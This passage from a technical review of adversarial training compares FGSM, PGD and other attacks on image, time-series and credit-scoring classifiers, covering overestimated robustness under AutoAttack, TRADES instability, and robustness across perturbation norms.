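With ordinary labels, one-step training was 4.2 points behind PGD-7 training. The best network also trained for longer, and at a limit of 4 instead of 8. In Wang and Zhang's full published results, long training at a limit of 4 gave 63.7% under PGD-100 with a test limit of 8, while long training at a limit of 8 gave only 55.2% on the same test. It is odd that training at half the test limit worked better, since the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training limit.

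Wang and Zhang averaged their main results over three training runs. To check for gradient masking, they attacked the best network with 1,000 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 61.4% with the cross-entropy loss and 59.3% with a margin loss, which compares the scores of the true class and the strongest wrong class. They also used perturbations computed on other networks to attack a network trained at a limit of 8. Its accuracy was at least 71.0%, so these perturbations did less damage than those computed on the network itself. Wang and Zhang concluded that there was no gradient masking.

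Their CIFAR-100 results already contained a warning sign. Under PGD-100 with cross-entropy loss, their best one-step network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one (25.3% vs. 23.4%), but with the margin loss it was less accurate (22.1% vs. 24.5%).

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein retested two versions of the method, including the 63.7% network. The table compares that network with the public PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The "score-ratio loss" is the second loss in AutoAttack.

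| Test attack | PGD-trained | Bilateral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 92.82% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, score-ratio loss, any wrong class | 46.03% | 36.58% |
| Auto-PGD, score-ratio loss, nine target classes | 44.28% | 29.73% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 44.75% | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 66.77% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 26.93% |

In the retest, the bilateral network's apparent lead of 16.5 points became a deficit of about 17 points. The exact deficit is uncertain because Wang and Zhang had compared the bilateral network with their own PGD-trained network, not the public one. The other version of the bilateral network scored 29.35%, the same as on RobustBench.

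Changing the loss made the biggest difference. If z is the true class's score, the score-ratio loss is

−(z − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

On a correctly classified image, the loss's denominator is the true class's score minus that of the second-best wrong class. Raising the loss therefore favours changes that close the gap between the true class and one wrong class while the other wrong classes still score lower. Targeting each of nine wrong classes in turn lowered accuracy by another 6.9 points.

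Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would not have revealed the network's weakness on its own. It left 66.77% accuracy, more than Wang and Zhang had measured with PGD-100. Comparing it to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gives a warning that neither score gives alone, because Square Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than Auto-PGD on this network but much less on the PGD-trained one.

### Why the longer attacks missed it

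Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a possible explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack on the margin loss tries to raise the strongest wrong class's score and lower the true class's score at once. These goals can require opposite changes to the same pixel, and the one with the steeper gradient then determines the direction. Ordinary gradient masking, in which the gradient rounds to zero, is an unlikely explanation because soft labels discourage probabilities very close to 1.

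Suppose raising a pixel lowers the true class's score by 3 per unit and the wrong class's score by 1. The margin loss rises by 2 per unit, so the attack raises the pixel. If the true class's score soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck. Lowering the pixel might have raised the wrong class's score enough to fool the network, but the gradient pointed the other way, and more steps in the same direction do not help.

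Ma and colleagues tested this by running PGD-20 on only the wrong class's score. This attack was less effective than attacking the margin loss on an ordinary PGD-trained network, but more effective on the bilateral network, even though it left out half of the objective. They name label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance, which fits the large effect of the labels in Wang and Zhang's results. They also warn that the usual checks for gradient masking do not detect the imbalance.

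They found the same pattern in three other methods, all of which lost more than 20 points in Croce and Hein's retest:

| Training method | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| One-step training with a random start | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| PGD-7 | 47.04% | 44.04% |

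Sensible adversarial training stops the attack once the loss passes a threshold, so its original score seemed to support weaker training attacks. Under AutoAttack, it scored almost 10 points below PGD training. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues lost only 2.9 points, about as much as PGD training, so training with a one-step attack does not by itself make a robustness score misleading. In the main retests, 48 of the 49 deterministic networks scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers, 13 of them by more than 10 points.

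### BIM, PGD and momentum attacks

Adding more attacks to a test helps little if they all work in the same way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or weakened thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested with attacks adapted to them. One defence was a group of networks trained to rank the wrong classes differently from one another. Its developers had tested it with three similar attacks: BIM, PGD and a momentum attack, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones.

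Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call these three attacks extremely similar and expect that if one fails, the others will too. All three follow gradients of a loss inside the same box, so a misleading gradient affects them all.

In the original tests, BIM tended to do more damage than PGD. The two attacks differ only in their starting point, so Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks had not converged. Each attack had taken ten steps of ε/10, which can be too few to make up for a bad random start. If raising a pixel always increases the loss, BIM takes the change in that pixel from 0 to ε. PGD may start at −ε and get only as far as 0, and its average over all random starts is three quarters of ε.

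They then strengthened the attack in stages, at a limit of 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Test attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| With a decision-boundary attack added | 5% |
| Decision-boundary attack repeated | 0% |

More than 250 steps brought no further gain. Unlike PGD, the decision-boundary attack starts at a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

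A weak training attack also reduces robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack could not reliably find adversarial examples. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its adversarially trained version is trained with PGD, but the attack can only approximate the gradient through the reconstruction. Croce and Hein measured this version's robust accuracy at 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%.

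### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Multi-step training can produce misleading gradients even when the network has no such extra component. TRADES, one of the most widely used multi-step methods, minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · D

where D is the largest difference the attack finds between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The attack does not use the label. A larger β gives more weight to robustness.

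In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with this method, using ten attack steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8. They varied β, the batch size and the learning rate, and trained ten networks from different random seeds for each setting on CIFAR-100. They kept the checkpoint from each run with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack.

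The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten, at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem depended heavily on the settings. At β = 3 with batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed it in all ten runs. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable, at β = 1. On Tiny-ImageNet, five of the six runs at β = 1 or 3 were unstable, but none of the three at β = 6. The robust accuracy of the original TRADES network, trained on CIFAR-10, fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08% under AutoAttack, a typical drop. A single run with a small β can therefore be badly misleading, but the study doesn't undermine TRADES results in general.

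Two CIFAR-100 networks trained with identical settings and different seeds show how misleading:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks 4.3 points more robust under PGD-10 but is 9.9 points less robust under AutoAttack. Choosing the best of several runs by PGD-10 accuracy would therefore favour the less robust one, even on held-out images.

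Li, Liang and colleagues also used FOSC, the measure of how far an attack is from converging, to detect the problem during training. In one run, FOSC rose sharply at pass 102 while PGD-10 accuracy hardly changed. The gradients at successive attack steps also stopped pointing in similar directions. In some later passes, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as in label leaking. The attack never uses the label, so the perturbation could not have revealed it. The researchers suggest that the network learned to make this particular attack fail.

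Some runs recovered without intervention after a brief drop in clean training accuracy. This suggested a remedy in which, when FOSC passes a threshold, random noise is added to the images in the next ten batches. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as in stable runs, while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

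Using ten attack steps therefore does not guarantee that training avoids gradient masking. However, the study did not include ordinary PGD training, and its measurements suggest that the instability came from the loss term that compares clean and attacked outputs. That term's gradient with respect to the weights spiked when the instability began, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady.

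### Checks for comparing training attacks

These cases suggest a minimum standard for any comparison of training attacks:

- Increase the steps and restarts of the test attack until accuracy stops falling, with steps large enough to cross the box. Use a loss based on class scores as well as cross-entropy, and aim at each wrong class in turn, because 1,000 steps on the wrong loss did not expose the bilateral network.
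- Run a gradient-free attack and compare it with the gradient-based ones. This exposed the unstable TRADES runs.
- Try perturbations computed on other networks. RobustBench lists a network with 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack that fell to 64.20% when the test added perturbations from the network it was based on.
- Train with several random seeds and report every run, including failures. At β = 3 with batches of 256, three of ten TRADES runs gave no sign of a problem.
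- Choose checkpoints on held-out images, not the test set, and with more than a short PGD attack. PGD-3 missed a complete collapse in Pan's experiment, and PGD-10 favoured the unstable TRADES networks.

Retests with stronger attacks do not support the claims for bilateral and sensible adversarial training. In these tests, friendly adversarial training with an unchanged perturbation limit only trades some robustness for higher clean accuracy.

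The claim that a moderately weaker multi-step attack is nearly as good for training holds up better. Wang and Zhang tested their two-step network only with cross-entropy attacks. Gowal and colleagues used stronger attacks and still found eight-step training nearly as good as ten-step training, with two-step training further behind.

The FastAT Benchmark is the best evidence on one-step training and meets most of these conditions. Its best one-step methods nearly matched averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, although some of them ranked differently under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack. But those methods add other training techniques to the single step, and one of them, NuAT, failed on a larger network in another group's tests.

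## How models trained on one attack fare against other attacks

Training on a stronger attack might make a network more robust to that attack but less robust to others. Testing each network only on its own training attack would not reveal this loss of robustness. Training one network on FGSM, one on BIM and one on PGD, then testing every network on every attack, would reveal it.

### A comparison without a grid

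Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, compared all three attacks on time series data, using seven types of network and six tasks. One task was to tell from brain activity whether a person's eyes were open, and the other five were to forecast quantities such as temperature and electricity use. For every network and task, they trained once with each attack on a mix of original and attacked data. They used five steps for BIM and PGD.

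They concluded that networks recover most easily from FGSM and least easily from PGD. The table averages their results over the seven networks. It reports accuracy for the eye task and root-mean-square error, where lower is better, for the forecasts.

| Task | FGSM, before training | BIM, before | PGD, before | FGSM, after training | BIM, after | PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye state | 61% | 73% | 62% | 78% | 78% | 67% |
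| Temperature | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Electricity use | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Humidity | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Wind speed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Hurricane strength | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The results on the eye task support their conclusion, but the forecasting results mostly don't. After training, PGD left the largest error only for electricity use. BIM left the largest error for temperature, humidity and wind speed, and FGSM for hurricanes.

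The bigger problem is that each trained network seems to have been tested only against the attack it was trained on. The 78% and 67% for the eye task come from different networks on different tests, so they can't show whether PGD training makes a network worse against FGSM. Galib and Bashyal also tuned the perturbation limit separately for different attacks and networks, between 0.1 and 0.3.

The test after training was also easy, because it reused perturbations computed on the original network. Such perturbations can stop working just because the weights have changed. One recurrent network scored 82.46% on BIM-perturbed data after BIM training, the same accuracy it had on clean data before that training. A new attack on the trained network might have lowered that score.

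Before adversarial training, BIM did much less damage than FGSM on the eye task. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weaker because it starts at the original input, but FGSM starts there too. Unequal perturbation limits or badly chosen step sizes are more likely explanations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM should always do worse than more powerful attacks, and that its results are mainly useful for detecting gradient masking, which is indicated when FGSM succeeds and multi-step attacks fail.

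### A grid of one-step attacks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a full grid on MNIST. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 images, with three random seeds at each of five perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255. All the attacks took a single step, so the grid does not cover BIM or PGD, but it includes two attacks of very different strength under the same perturbation limit.

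Two of the attacks limited how much each pixel could change. One was FGSM. The other, a scaled-gradient attack, multiplies the gradient by a constant so that its largest entry equals the limit. Only the pixel with the steepest slope moves by the full limit, and most pixels move much less. At a limit of 8/255, FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points, and the scaled-gradient attack lowered it by 5.5. A third attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead.

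The table shows accuracy at a limit of 16/255, or a Euclidean length of 1 for the third attack.

| Training attack | Clean | Under FGSM | Under scaled gradient | Under Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 29.6% | 76.6% | 43.0% |
| Scaled gradient | 90.9% | 53.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% |
| FGSM | 90.7% | 72.1% | 86.6% | 66.8% |
| Euclidean attack | 91.6% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 69.6% |

In the grid, the FGSM-trained network was more accurate than the scaled-gradient network under all three attacks, including the scaled-gradient attack itself. If each network had been tested only on its own training attack, as in the time-series study, the scaled-gradient network, trained on the weakest attack, would have looked the most robust, with 82.1% accuracy.

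The same was true at the other four limits. So at each limit, the stronger training attack also improved robustness to other attacks. Its only clear drawback was at 32/255, where clean accuracy was 85.9% after FGSM training and 91.4% after scaled-gradient training. But none of the networks was tested against a multi-step attack, so the grid cannot show how robust they really were.

### A credit-scoring grid with PGD

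*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to confirm that PGD training makes models less robust to other attacks. Its models predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, from data scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacks may change only what an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as stated income, and by at most 0.1. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01. In each training set, a fifth of the samples were adversarial, and the results are averages over five splits of the data.

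They tested every model on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and random noise that sets some values to their minimum or maximum. They report accuracy and AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a better score than a randomly chosen defaulted one. Each cell below gives the neural network's accuracy, then its AUC.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
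| None | 81.5%, 0.901 | 80.0%, 0.873 | 80.0%, 0.872 | 81.0%, 0.878 | 78.6%, 0.855 |
| FGSM | 84.8%, 0.897 | 88.0%, 0.952 | 88.2%, 0.954 | 83.7%, 0.891 | 81.8%, 0.852 |
| PGD | 83.5%, 0.895 | 86.7%, 0.954 | 87.0%, 0.959 | 83.0%, 0.895 | 80.6%, 0.854 |

The PGD-trained network is 0.7 to 1.3 points less accurate than the FGSM-trained one in every column, even under PGD, but its AUC is slightly higher under every attack. The two results differ because accuracy depends on the model's cutoff between repayment and default. On clean data, the PGD-trained network predicted 15,566 defaults and the FGSM-trained one 14,044. Most of the loans were repaid, so predicting fewer defaults can raise accuracy without improving how the model ranks applicants.

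The logistic regression results suggest that differences of this size don't come from the attack. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box, and PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 are more than enough to reach it. The FGSM and PGD test results for logistic regression are identical. Training on either attack should therefore give the same model, apart from chance or other details of training. Yet clean accuracy was 83.1% after FGSM training and 81.7% after PGD training, though the AUC was 0.898 in both cases.

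The scores under FGSM and PGD also need care because the trained networks did better on attacked data than on clean data. The FGSM-trained network caught 68.4% of defaults on clean data and 84.7% under FGSM. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to recognise the fixed-size perturbation. The attacks push defaulting borrowers towards the "repaid" class, so a recognisable perturbation is itself a sign of default. This effect resembles label leaking, and here it also occurred with 40-step PGD. The DeepFool and noise columns are better evidence, and they show no loss in AUC from training with PGD instead of FGSM for any of the three model types.

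### Why an FGSM-trained network can win against FGSM

On images, networks trained on FGSM sometimes beat networks trained on iterative attacks when the test attack is FGSM. *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction* gives results for a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Each cell gives accuracy under a weaker version of the test attack, then a stronger one.

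| Training attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38%, 24% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 6% | 0%, 0% |
| FGSM | 85%, 85% | 51%, 0% | 63%, 7% | 67%, 21% |
| BIM | 84%, 79% | 76%, 63% | 82%, 72% | 81%, 70% |

In the stronger tests, the FGSM-trained network was 6 points ahead of the BIM-trained network under FGSM and 63 points behind it under BIM. It was also far behind under DeepFool and C&W, which neither network had trained on, so the BIM-trained network's advantage does not come only from having trained on BIM.

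When FGSM and BIM have the same per-pixel limit, they choose from the same set of perturbations, and an attacker can use either. An image is therefore safe only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. A network that scores 85% under FGSM and 0% under BIM has a robust accuracy of 0%, while the BIM-trained network's is at most 63%. The first network's 6-point lead under FGSM would matter only if attackers were limited to one step.

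A model trained on FGSM can score higher against FGSM than a model trained on an iterative attack. Label leaking can cause this, and so can a curved loss that makes FGSM overshoot. Training on an iterative attack makes both less likely, but it usually lowers clean accuracy, which also limits accuracy under weak attacks. In the extreme case, the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had no robustness to PGD.

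Transformers can fail in the same way. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on FGSM with a random start at a limit of 4/255. After 57 passes, it scored 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD-100. At pass 43, before its robustness to PGD collapsed, it had scored only 0.8 points lower under PGD-10 than a network trained with a penalty on large input gradients.

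When FGSM training does not collapse, it gives results close to those of PGD training under other attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a Swin Transformer on several datasets with either FGSM or PGD-7. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the FGSM-trained networks' accuracy averaged 0.39 points lower under PGD-10 and 0.35 points higher on clean images than that of the PGD-trained networks. The pattern was similar under AutoAttack on the two datasets where it was tested. These differences are in the direction expected from training with a stronger attack, but FGSM training took only a quarter of the time.

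In *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained on FGSM with an added penalty were slightly more accurate than PGD-trained ones against PGD perturbations computed for other networks. But such perturbations are usually weaker than ones computed for the network being tested, so they are a poor way to rank two networks.

An attack that is stronger against one model is not necessarily stronger against another. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) computed perturbations on a neural network and used them against a malware detector built from decision trees. FGSM, usually the weaker attack, succeeded in up to 52.89% of attempts and PGD in up to 45.19%. PGD's perturbations were 21.4% smaller on average, which may partly explain the difference.

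### Perturbations measured in other norms

So far, the test attacks have mostly stayed inside the box used in training, but a real loss could still occur outside it. A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The box limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

These limits allow quite different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 12 could not do that, but could change 12 values from 0 to 1. Training within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 never includes such a large change to a single value.

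Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, and many weak features are each weakly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by that amount, which moves the mean of the sum to −200, but can barely change the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

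A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attack and on the weak ones to resist the ℓ1 attack. It cannot do both, because examples of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack look exactly the same as examples of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack: the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, no better than always predicting one class.

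In this model, training with a better ℓ∞ attack would make the classifier less robust in the ℓ1 norm by driving it away from the weak features that protect it there. Tramèr and Boneh stress that real data are much more complicated and that the model does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

Their experiments found a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and another at an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The ℓ∞-trained network withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 71.0% of images, but withstood attacks in both norms on only 16.4%. The ℓ1-trained network withstood ℓ1 attacks on 66.2% of images, ℓ∞ attacks on 53.4%, and both on 53.1%. So ℓ1 training protected against ℓ∞ attacks much better than ℓ∞ training protected against ℓ1 attacks.

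On MNIST, PGD training at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 0.0% to 91.4%, but accuracy under ℓ2 attacks only from 8.5% to 11.3%. More recent networks have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than in the ℓ∞ norm alone, and 23.5 points lower in each model's worst norm. ℓ1 attacks reduced the accuracy of ℓ∞-trained models the most.

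These experiments compare networks trained in different norms, or test networks outside the norm they trained in, so they don't show that searching the ℓ∞ box more thoroughly does harm. The MNIST grid of Ismalej and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. At every limit, training on FGSM instead of the weaker scaled-gradient attack also improved accuracy under the Euclidean attack, for example from 24.8% to 38.9% at the largest.

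At that limit, training in the right norm still mattered more than training on larger perturbations. The network trained on the Euclidean attack scored 49.9%, 11 points more than the FGSM-trained one, although FGSM's perturbations were larger even in Euclidean norm (2.6 on average, compared with 1.5).

### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to combine attacks in training. Both apply every attack to every image. The network then trains either on all the attacked versions, with equal weight, or only on the version with the highest loss.

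The table shows the share of test images that the networks still classified correctly under both types of perturbation. "Spatial" attacks shift the image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. The last row shows the best possible result if one network could match the specialised networks on both attacks.

| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial |
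|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 0.2% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Other attack only | 0.0% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, equal weight | 82.9% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, highest loss | 83.8% | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict between attacks | 91.4% | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks worked far better than training on only one, but the network scored 5 to 8 points lower than the specialised networks. On CIFAR-10 the combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they could fit both attacks but had difficulty generalising. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

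The computation needed for the attacks also grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, so training on three ten-step attacks takes 30 attack steps per image.

Adding norms to adversarial training also requires an attack that works well in each. Standard PGD for the ℓ1 norm changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient at each step, so ten steps change at most ten values. Tramèr and Boneh designed a replacement that changes many of the values with the steepest gradients at each step.

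An MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together appeared to resist even strong gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks lowered its accuracy to 52%. Training against the ℓ∞ attack had made its first layer ignore pixel values below the attack's limit. For example, suppose a filter outputs zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 cannot raise them enough to activate the filter. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2 can activate it by turning four black pixels fully white, but the filter's gradient is zero at black pixels, so PGD does not find this change.

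Tramèr and Boneh also found this masking in the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Its training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was even lower than that of the networks trained on those attacks, although those networks were much more robust to them. ℓ∞ training therefore made attacks in other norms fail without making the network robust in those norms. The masking comes from the ℓ∞ threat model and the simple black-and-white images, and the experiment does not show whether training on a weaker ℓ∞ attack would have avoided it.

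*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduced multi steepest descent, which combines several norms in a single attack. At each step, it computes one move per norm and keeps the move that raises the loss the most. Later work uses it as a baseline. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100, multi steepest descent scored 15.21%, and the paper's own method, which sends each input to a suitable mixture of specialised networks, scored 18.23%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they scored 35.84% and 39.65% respectively.

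Scores for several norms are hard to compare between papers. *S2O* reports one set of results with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and another with limits of 8/255 and 1.5. The ℓ1 limit is 12 in both. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores. The share of images that survive both attacks can't exceed the lower of those two scores, so it is never higher than their average.

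In credit scoring, training on a mixture of attacks reduced performance very little. The transformer that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and noise together had an AUC of 0.917 under DeepFool, higher than after training on any single attack. Under noise, its AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.879 after training on noise alone. In *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025) also combined several attacks to train a system that detects network intrusions. But they added label smoothing, random noise and a network that cleans the input, so the effect of combining attacks is hard to separate from the rest.

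A model that resists each type of perturbation separately may not resist a mix of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split its budget, for example by using half the rotation and half the pixel change on the same image. Accuracy then fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They had proved that this kind of split gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and networks are often close to linear near the data.

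### Other perturbation limits and random noise

Robustness carries over from a larger perturbation limit to a smaller one, but not the reverse. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an image that is safe at the larger limit is safe at the smaller one. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) relies on this, training only at 8/255 and testing at 2, 4 and 8/255. A network trained at the smaller limit may still do better at that limit, because it usually keeps more accuracy on clean images.

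Training at one perturbation limit does not guarantee robustness at larger ones. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 kept substantial robustness at larger limits, but the one trained at 0.1 was only moderately robust, and its robustness did not extend to larger limits.

Random noise differs from these attacks because it is not chosen to raise the loss. In the credit-scoring grid, gradient-based adversarial training slightly reduced the AUC under noise for all three types of model, by 0.001 to 0.006 compared with ordinary training. PGD training reduced it no more than FGSM training did. Training on noise raised the AUC under noise, by 0.018 for the neural network, but did not improve resistance to FGSM or PGD.
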